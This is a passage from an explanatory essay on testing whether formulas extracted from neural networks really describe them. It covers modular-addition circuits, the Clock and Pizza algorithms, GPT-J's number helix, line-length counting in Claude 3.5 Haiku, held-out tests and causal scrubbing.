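The sine in the multiplication formula probably has a similar explanation. That formula multiplies x₁ by the sum of x₀ and a correction, 1/(1.6555 − 31.261 sin x₀). The sine of a whole number (in radians) varies almost at random from one number to the next. For example, sin 500 is −0.47, sin 501 is −1.00 and sin 502 is −0.61. A reciprocal with a sine in it can therefore be large for a few whole numbers and small for the rest. This one is largest in magnitude at x₀ = 933. Two shorter formulas on the front have different correction terms, but for 933 × 982 all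 three formulas subtract between 912,000 and 916,000 from the true product, 916,206. An error of that size on one problem would account for over 99 per cent of the squared error of the plain product.

Llama's recorded answer to 933 × 982 was therefore probably only about 1,000. The error may come from the notebook's code rather than Llama's arithmetic. Llama often explains its working, and the code uses a series of text patterns to find the final number, so it may have picked out the wrong one.

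The temperature formula has three reciprocals, which become very large near 51.87, 129.65 and 168.86. Each of these values is just below a whole number, so each reciprocal could be fitting a single wrong answer, at 52, 130 and 169 degrees respectively.

Choosing by description length would still have rejected the plain sum. The selected addition formula has 17 more symbols and four constants, which add about 62 bits, but its smaller squared error removes 78. Without the one problem that starts with 69, the smaller error would remove only about 18 bits, and description length would clearly favor the plain sum. Squaring the errors causes much of the trouble, because one error of 600 then counts as much as 36 errors of 100. A measure that limits the influence of any single answer would have been safer.

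Llama makes real mistakes. In the notebook, it gives 972 + 373 as 1,445, which is 100 too high. Mistakes like this could follow a rule about digits and carries, but the search received each number whole, not split into digits, so it had little chance of finding such a rule.

The best evidence of a systematic error comes from counting ones in bit strings. The notebook uses 25 random strings of four bits, which should contain two ones on average, and Llama's answers average 2.92. But only 16 such strings exist, and 25 random draws would usually include about 13 of them. The selected formula has seven constants, so it's hardly shorter than a list of Llama's answers. For addition, multiplication and temperature, overfitting explains the extra terms much better than a systematic error does.

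### Laws across layers

People can also find laws inside networks without a search program. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (2023), Hangfeng He and Weijie Su studied networks that sort inputs into classes. At each layer, they measured how spread out each class is compared with the distances between classes. They found that every layer reduces this quantity, D, by about the same factor:

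$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0$$

where l is the number of the layer and ρ is a constant below 1. If ρ is 0.5, eight layers reduce D by a factor of 256. He and Su observed the pattern in several kinds of network and on several datasets. It emerges during training, so it is not simply a result of how they measure D. In 2024 they reported a similar law for how language models improve their prediction of the next word from layer to layer.

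These laws describe a summary of each layer and don't explain what any particular layer computes. They also rest on few data points, one per layer. He and Su's main evidence is that the logarithm of D falls along a nearly straight line, with correlations close to −1, rather than a comparison with other curves.

A high correlation is a weak test of a curve's shape. If the logarithm of D in an eight-layer network fell in proportion to l^1.5, its correlation with l would still be −0.993. If it fell in proportion to l², the correlation would be −0.976. Both curves would contradict the claim that every layer contributes equally. Comparing individual layers reveals much more, because with l^1.5 the last layer would reduce the logarithm by more than twice as much as the second.

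He and Su also chose what to measure. Anyone who tries many summaries of a layer and reports the one that gives a straight line is searching by hand, with the same risk of a chance fit as a program. So many networks show the pattern that luck is an unlikely explanation here, but this does not rule out another formula with a similar curve.

### Testing where the formulas disagree

A researcher can choose almost any input for a network, whereas Kepler could only observe the planets in their existing orbits. The quickest way to tell two formulas apart is therefore to find an input on which they disagree strongly and run the network on it.

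Asking Llama a few more questions would help test the formulas. The selected multiplication formula predicts that Llama will answer about −57,700 to 223 × 500. If Llama has a systematic problem with 69, it should also make large mistakes on 69 + 200 and 69 + 850. As a null control, one could shuffle Llama's errors among the 50 addition problems, add them to the correct answers and run the search again. If PySR finds formulas that fit the shuffled errors equally well, the original formulas are not evidence of a pattern.

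A blind test like the one proposed for hidden variables could also measure how often extracted formulas are right in general. This time the researchers would reveal the variables and train networks to different levels of accuracy, to find out how accurate a network has to be for a search to find the right formula rather than a lookalike. They should also train some networks on data that no short formula describes, to measure how often the search returns a convincing formula anyway.

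## Does the network use the law that fits it?

A formula can fit an activation perfectly even if the network never uses that activation. More data will not reveal this, because the activation and the output both depend on the input and can vary together. Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the activation.

The most thorough tests of whether a network uses the law that fits it concern arithmetic and counting. Researchers worked out most of the tested laws by hand, but automatically extracted laws should have to pass the same kinds of tests. In two cases, closer study led researchers to revise or dispute a law that had fitted well.

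### Modular addition

Clocks add modulo 12. The count starts again after 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The transformer learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

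The network gives every possible answer c a score, and its answer is the c with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues found that the scores closely follow

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where k takes only five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and each αₖ is a fitted weight.

Addition modulo 5 with a single cosine, w = 2π/5, is a smaller case that shows why this works. If a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7, which is 2 modulo 5.

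| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(7 − c)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The right answer gets the highest score because 7 − 2 is exactly one full turn. With 113 possible answers, one cosine leaves too little margin. For k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If all five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores about 1.4.

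To compute these scores, the network first turns each number into points on circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Its attention heads and neurons then combine the points for a and b using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights do the same for c.

The formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the right answers.

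| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using one frequency | 3% higher |
| Keep only the 10 directions in the neurons' activations that the law uses | 50% lower |
| Remove those 10 directions and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27 (random guessing gives 4.73) |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 70% lower |

The network therefore depends on what the law describes and performs slightly better without the rest. The changes to the neurons are more informative than removing frequencies from the final scores, because removing them shows which parts of the output matter but not how the network computed them.

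*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network. Interventions on the weights showed that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that add modulo some number and place their inputs on circles do not all follow the same law. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. Both placed their inputs on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention followed the law above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

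The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and attention makes this easier. The network with constant attention instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. They call this method the Pizza, because the network then works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. The midpoint's angle is half of w(a + b), give or take half a turn, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network can double the angle using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting scores are

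$$\text{score}(c) \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The Pizza formula is the Clock formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. In the modulo 5 example, 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. The Pizza therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 with that circle alone.

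Zhong and colleagues tested which formula each network followed in three ways:

- They measured how the scores respond to a tiny change in the position of a or b. The Pizza starts with an average, so a change to either has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. The average similarity between the two responses was 99 per cent for the constant-attention network and 33 per cent for the ordinary one.
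- They checked whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. It did so strongly in the constant-attention network and much less in the ordinary one.
- They reduced the numbers that represent each input to a single circle. The constant-attention network then got only 33 per cent of answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91 per cent right. The ordinary network got everything right with three circles.

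With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75 per cent and blamed the rest on noise. The two formulas have a correlation of 0.90 over all inputs, so a network that follows one will also seem to follow the other fairly well.

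Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as it increased. In wider networks, the transition occurred at stronger attention. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the input numbers in a circle. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

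*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. That may be true, but an algorithm abstract enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza does not determine whether a score depends on a − b.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one. The network has to output that single permutation for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40 per cent of the pairs, which leaves 8,640 for testing.

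Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a law based on *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The score of answer c is

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_\rho \alpha_\rho\, \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is right, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case, because its matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

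The main network used two representations. The "sign" is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The two representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and using only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the parts of the network that the law relies on ruined the network's performance, while removing the parts classed as noise did no harm.

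Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded that the network's neurons detect simple facts about where objects end up, rather than multiplying matrices.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. It does so only if the first permutation moves the object from place 5 to some place m, and the second moves whatever is in m to place 1. The neuron adds a number for the first permutation and a number for the second, each depending on m:

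| Place m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for the first permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for the second permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when both permutations have the same m. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish zero from negative sums. There are 25 questions of this kind (five starting places and five destinations), and their answers identify the permutation. The permutations that give the same answer form a *coset*. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that use other cosets, including at least two for the sign in every network.

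The fit to the scores cannot settle this dispute, because both accounts give an answer a higher score the more objects it puts in the right place. Chughtai and colleagues' law does this because the trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. Counting how many of the 25 questions an answer gets right has the same effect. The two accounts also predict that the network stores its inputs in the same small set of directions, so many of the ablations would turn out the same way under either account.

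The accounts differ over individual neurons. Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values before its output step, one for each coset, whereas an arbitrary mixture of the numbers in a matrix would usually take many more. They then tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments. Even so, they write that it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams had interpreted the same kind of network so differently.

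Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to unify the accounts with a new description of the circuit, based on what they call ρ-sets. They also turned their explanation into compact proofs, which guarantee that a network reaches some minimum accuracy and take less computation than running it on every input. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a weak guarantee or none, so this test is more demanding than explaining most of the variance.

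### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

They looked at how GPT-J's activations change from one number to the next and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as a steady trend. This suggested a *helix*, a curve that goes round in circles while moving forward. In their version, one straight line is combined with four circles:

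$$h_a \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

where hₐ is the list of activations for the number a, and C is a table of fitted weights. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, with 36 degrees for each unit. The number 37 is therefore at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees. Adding 26 turns it by another 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, to 468, which is the same as 108 degrees, or a last digit of 3. This is correct, because 37 + 26 = 63. The circle with period 100 and the line show roughly how large the number is.

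Researchers tested whether the models use the helix by changing the activations for the first number. For example, they could give the model 52 + 26, replace the activations for 52 with the helix's values for 37, and measure how much the score of 63 rises. They compared the helix with the real activations for the new number and with three rival fits: the top nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest increase in score at any layer of GPT-J.

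| Task | Real activations | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

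For addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations and the principal components only 74 per cent. By construction, nine principal components reproduce the activations at least as closely as any nine-term curve can, but part of what they reproduce is variation that GPT-J does not use for addition. For division, multiplication and solving equations, the principal components do better than the helix, so the activations probably contain something that matters for those tasks and that the helix does not capture.

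As a null control, Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and that helix had no causal effect. Removing the real helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

When GPT-J adds a and b, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the final position. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b worked better than 27 principal components. Formulas fitted to the inputs of about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons, with the other neurons fixed at their averages, gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real inputs.

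How the models produce the helix for a + b is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate that calculation. A Pizza-like method could also produce the helix, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. The evidence for the a + b helix is also weaker in Llama than in the other models. Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of narrow rules for such sums, which might be the same calculation seen one neuron at a time.

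Later work supports the circles but suggests that a model may not use every circle that fits a task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B reasons about months, weekdays and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that the model turns such problems into ordinary numbers and uses the same base-10 addition for all of them, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. We would expect a general law to be reused across tasks in this way. Language models also have a circle with 12 positions for the months, but Llama apparently doesn't use it for these sums. A researcher who found that circle could easily conclude that it does, because the circle looks ideal for adding months.

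*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In models trained only on addition, whether circles appear depends partly on how the text is divided into tokens. If a number spans several tokens, the model has to add modulo 1,000 to get each one, and circles appear. If every number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm. A transformer can therefore add without using the helix.

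### Counting the characters in a line

A language model that continues text with a fixed line width has to decide whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens of varying lengths and no character counts, so it has to work out the count for itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The rule it needs is simple:

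$$\text{start a new line if} \quad \text{line width} - \text{characters so far} < \text{length of the next word}$$

A weighted sum of Haiku's activations after the second layer predicts the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, called a one-dimensional *manifold*, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or need some very large activations. A curve avoids both problems, and the model can rotate it.

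Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with two interventions. When they removed its six dimensions at one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed six random dimensions. In the second test, they took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activations for 42 with those for other counts. Haiku's prediction of whether the line would break changed to match the new count, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to cause this. The second test is stronger because it sets the count to a chosen value rather than only causing damage.

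They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the number of characters so far until it lines up, with a slight offset, with the curve for the line width. These heads respond strongly when the count is just below the width, whatever the width is. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word vary in separate directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scores 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

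Studying the mechanism also led Gurnee and colleagues to a failure that the simple rule would not predict. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break can attend to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols appear in lists of changes to computer code, where it may make sense to start counting after them. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary text without changing the line's length, it drew the heads' attention away from the last line break, and Haiku often failed to predict the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most came mainly from code, and they also tended to draw the most attention away from the line break. "Characters since the last line break" is therefore a good law for ordinary prose, but only an approximation of what Haiku counts.

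T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in publicly available models. It found smooth curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, with three dimensions explaining 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the average activations. GPT-2's curve was much less regular, and the GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 per cent of line breaks correctly. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku.

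This replication supports the claim that the curve exists, but not that the models use it, because T-Tech did not intervene on them. In its figures, models whose counts were easier to read did not always predict line breaks better. A probe read the count fairly well from Pythia-160m (R² = 0.74), but the model predicted only 36 per cent of line breaks. For a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma-3, the R² was only 0.49, although every Gemma-3 model tested predicted at least 64 per cent. T-Tech also found that the curves complete one turn about every 155 characters and noted that this is close to the line width of 150. Every text had that width, so the match may come from the range of counts in the data. Repeating the analysis with other widths would test this.

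### What people had to supply

Computers did much of the work in all these studies, but a person nearly always supplied the form of the law.

| Law | What programs did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Found the frequencies and fitted the weights | The trigonometric algorithm |
| Clock or Pizza | Sorted trained networks into the two types | Both formulas |
| Permutations | Measured how well each account fitted | The group theory behind both accounts |
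| Helix | Found periods 2, 5 and 10 and fitted the curve | The helical form, and period 100 partly because people count in base 10 |
| Character count | Found sparse features and traced their influence on the output | Test texts, and the idea that the features form a curve |

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to automated discovery. They first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They then used a sparse dictionary and found ten features that are active over different ranges of the character count, but they understood the features' roles only after testing them on texts they had designed. They say the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and call for methods that find such structures automatically.

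A symbolic search might have found some of these laws if it had been run on the right pieces. The full formula for addition modulo 113 has a complexity of 54, which is long for current searches, but a single cosine, α cos(w(a + b − c)), has a complexity of only 10. Separating the frequencies first would turn one very hard search into five much easier ones. Fourier analysis can separate them automatically, but someone has to suspect that the network uses waves.

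### What would show that a law is used

The best evidence that a network uses a law is an intervention that produces the specific new output the law predicts. In GPT-J, for example, a researcher could take 23 + 45 and set the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 to their values for 26 + 45, while leaving the line and the circle with period 100 unchanged. The changed circles would then indicate a sum ending in 1, and the unchanged parts would indicate a sum near 68. If GPT-J combines them as the helix account suggests, it should answer 71.

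That experiment would show that GPT-J uses the circles, but not how it uses them to add. Testing how it adds requires an intervention for which rival laws predict different results, as the Clock and the Pizza do for removing all but one circle. The researcher also has to decide before the test how to translate activations into the law's variables, because an unrestricted translation can make almost any algorithm match the network, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

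The unexplained step in GPT-J needs to be tested by direct replacement. A researcher could use the proposed trigonometric formula to compute the helix for a + b from the fitted helices for a and b, then substitute the result for what layers 14 to 18 produce. If the law is right, GPT-J should give nearly the same answers as before, including the same wrong ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments used only problems that the model had solved, so they left out the 19.5 per cent of sums that GPT-J gets wrong, which are the best cases for testing whether the law describes GPT-J or just addition.

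## How to test an extracted law on held-out behaviour

The simplest way to test a formula is to fit it to a random four-fifths of the recorded activations and check it against the rest. This exposes most formulas that fit by chance, but not those that match the network only on the kinds of input recorded, because both sets contain the same kinds.

### Simplified networks on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match the original on new kinds of input. They simplified the activations much as researchers do before a formula search, but did not fit formulas.

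They trained small transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer of the trained network seems to work out how deeply each bracket is nested. An attention head in the second layer then finds the most recent bracket that is still open. To do this, it compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position with a similar list for every earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified the comparison in three ways:

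- They kept only the few directions along which the lists vary most, which is closely related to PCA.
- They replaced each list with the nearest of a small set of typical lists.
- They made the head attend only to the best match, although the original spreads some of its attention over other positions.

They chose the directions and the typical lists from 1,000 training strings. The table compares the first and third simplifications with the network. The second behaved much like the first.

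| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | Four directions kept | Best match only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | 100% | Almost always the same prediction | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Considerably different | Close match |
| Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% | Different | Slightly more accurate than the network |

A random test split would not have revealed the problem with the "best match only" version, which differed from the network only on nesting deeper than any in the training strings. A random split would have revealed the problem with the four-direction version, because almost every long string has its own pattern.

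The four-direction version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost some of the detail needed to tell depths apart, so it tended to pick a bracket whose depth was off by an even number. The eight-direction version still failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the network got right.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The problem was worst for an attention head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the code. With 16 directions kept for that head, the simplified network matched the original on 75 per cent of the characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java did not noticeably affect the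 match, so testing only on more deeply nested code would not have revealed the problem.

A formula search can fail in the same way, because leaving out a quantity that hardly varies in the fitting data adds almost no error until the inputs change. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting on more varied data might help in some cases.

### A test in eight steps

Suppose a researcher wants to test a formula for when a language model will start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relevant quantities are the number of characters so far on the current line, the line width and the length of the next word.

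1. Write down the target, the allowed operations, the size limit and the passing score before the search. Every choice left open is another chance of a lucky result. Five possible targets, four sets of operations and three size limits allow 60 searches. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 95 per cent.

2. Use separate data to fit the formulas, to choose one from the Pareto front, and to run the final test. If 20 formulas are equally good and each measured error is typically off by 5 per cent, the best of them will look about 9 per cent better than it is. The final data work only once. A researcher who fails the test and then adjusts the formula needs new data.

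3. Split the data by document, value range and combination of values. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so if a researcher puts a random fifth of tokens in the test set, 96 per cent of them will have an immediate neighbour in the fitting data. Splitting by document prevents this. To test a new range, she could fit on line widths of 60 to 100 and test on 120 to 150. To test a new combination, she could leave out wide lines that are nearly full, while fitting on wide lines that are nearly empty and narrow lines that are nearly full. A formula that combines the two quantities wrongly may fail only there.

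4. Run null controls and equally small rivals. Null controls show how well the search can fit when there is no law to find. A weighted sum or a small lookup table, with as many fitted numbers as the formula, shows whether the formula's particular form matters.

5. Replace the component with the formula and measure the whole network's behaviour, with every other weight frozen. Retraining those weights around the formula, as Tan and colleagues did with the Lorenz system, can reduce the errors, but the result is no longer the network that the formula was meant to describe.

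6. Predict the effect of interventions before making them. Take a line with 42 characters, a width of 80 and a next word of eight letters. If the researcher sets the count to 75, only five characters remain, so the model should start a new line. A prediction written down beforehand leaves less room to explain away a failure.

7. Report the worst cases as well as the average. If a formula passes 10,000 random tests, its failure rate on such inputs is probably below 0.03 per cent. But the symbols "@@", which disrupted Haiku's count, might not occur in any of those inputs. The researcher should therefore look for failures deliberately and report the worst document, the worst range and the largest single error.

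8. Repeat the procedure on networks trained from other random starts. If the same law appears each time, it probably reflects how networks of this kind learn the task. If it does not, it may still be right about the first network, since networks can learn either the Clock or the Pizza.

Splitting by document also affects how certain the results are. Suppose the data contain 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and errors within a document have a correlation of 0.1. The average error over all 500,000 tokens is then only about as precise as an average over 10,000 independent tokens.

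As with GPT-J's sums, the data should include inputs that the network gets wrong. Van Breda and Acar kept only equations that their transformer reconstructed correctly. This made it easier to tell what an intervention had broken, but they could not check whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model.

Even a successful intervention may be misleading. Suppose one activation, u, tracks the character count, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, v, stays constant on ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher who shifts u and v together will change the output and may wrongly conclude that the model uses u. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that methods for intervening on combinations of activations could produce illusions of this kind. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues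 (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way the methods were trained and evaluated. Whichever view is right, it's worth checking that an intervention produces only activations that also occur on ordinary inputs. In this example, the check would show that v had moved outside its usual range.

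### Scoring a replacement

A researcher can express the result of a replacement test as the share of the component's contribution that the formula preserves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{formula}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_formula is its loss when the formula replaces the component, and L_ablated is its loss when the component always outputs the same value, such as its average output. If L_original is 2.00, L_formula is 2.10 and L_ablated is 3.00, the score is (3.00 − 2.10)/(3.00 − 2.00) = 0.90.

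A simple baseline can score almost as high as the formula's 0.90. If a weighted sum of the same inputs gives a loss of 2.12, it scores 0.88, so the formula improves on it by only 0.02. By the same measure, the formulas for one layer of Qwen add only about 0.01 to the score of PCA alone.

The score also depends on the ablation. Suppose that setting the component's output to zero, instead of its average, raises the loss to 12.00. The same formula then scores 9.90/10.00 = 0.99, although it is no more accurate. If the ablation hardly changes the loss, because another component does the same job, the denominator is close to zero and the score means very little.

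Later layers can hide a formula's errors. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and the right one leads by 10 points. A formula that reduces the lead to 6 may be badly wrong about the component, but the answer stays the same and the loss rises by only about 0.002. Many transformers also rescale their activations before each layer, which can partly undo an error in overall size. The researcher should therefore also compare the formula's output with the component's, and separately examine inputs where the two answers were nearly tied. A large error at the component's output may still have little effect if it lies in a direction that no later layer uses.

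An extracted circuit or formula can also achieve a low loss while behaving differently from the network. Van Breda and Acar's full transformer ranked the logarithm first in 31 per cent of the test equations that called for it, while one of their extracted circuits did so in 66 per cent. The circuit is better at the task, so it describes the transformer poorly. Comparing the two outputs on each input would reveal this mismatch, as well as any formula that makes as many mistakes as the network but on different inputs.

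### Causal scrubbing

A replacement test checks whether a formula is good enough to replace a component. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes how to check whether a network ignores everything an explanation treats as irrelevant.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks that activation A records whether the first is above 3, activation B records whether the second is above 3, and the output depends only on whether at least one of them is. If she is right, then when she runs the network on (5, 6, 7), she can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), where the first number is also above 3, and B's with the one from (1, 9, 2), where the second is. Any part of the network that is supposed not to matter can take its activations from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, working back from the output to the inputs,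 and repeats this for many random inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research scores the result so that 100 per cent is the network's normal loss and 0 per cent is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. One test used a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The explanation was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The explanation scored 88 per cent with details of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent with details of the third instead, and 72 per cent with both. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail.

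Another test concerned *induction heads*, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later "A", they make "B" more likely. A simple account of how they work scored 35 per cent. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers added several other routes by which information reaches the heads, including comparisons of three tokens in a row.

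To apply the method to an extracted formula, a researcher can split a component's output into the formula's value and a remainder:

$$\text{output}(x) = f(x) + r(x)$$

A researcher can test the formula by keeping f(x) for the current input and taking the remainder of the activation from another input. An ordinary replacement test sets the remainder to zero, which may give later layers activations of an unusual size. Swapping keeps the remainder's normal size and only breaks its connection with the current input. If performance drops, the remainder probably carried information that the formula lacks. Redwood Research used this approach for one head in the bracket network.

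Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two quantities that always vary together in the data. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out components that suppress a rule where the rule doesn't apply. Without a split like the one above, it is hard to apply to continuous quantities, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

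A score of 72 per cent is also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, a co-author wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the numbers, and suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. Another researcher reported that the law for modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing. But Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research.

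### Proofs about a network's accuracy

A test on sampled inputs can miss a rare failure, but a proof covers every input. Michaud and colleagues' proof for binary addition applied only to the extracted program. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved statements about the trained network itself.

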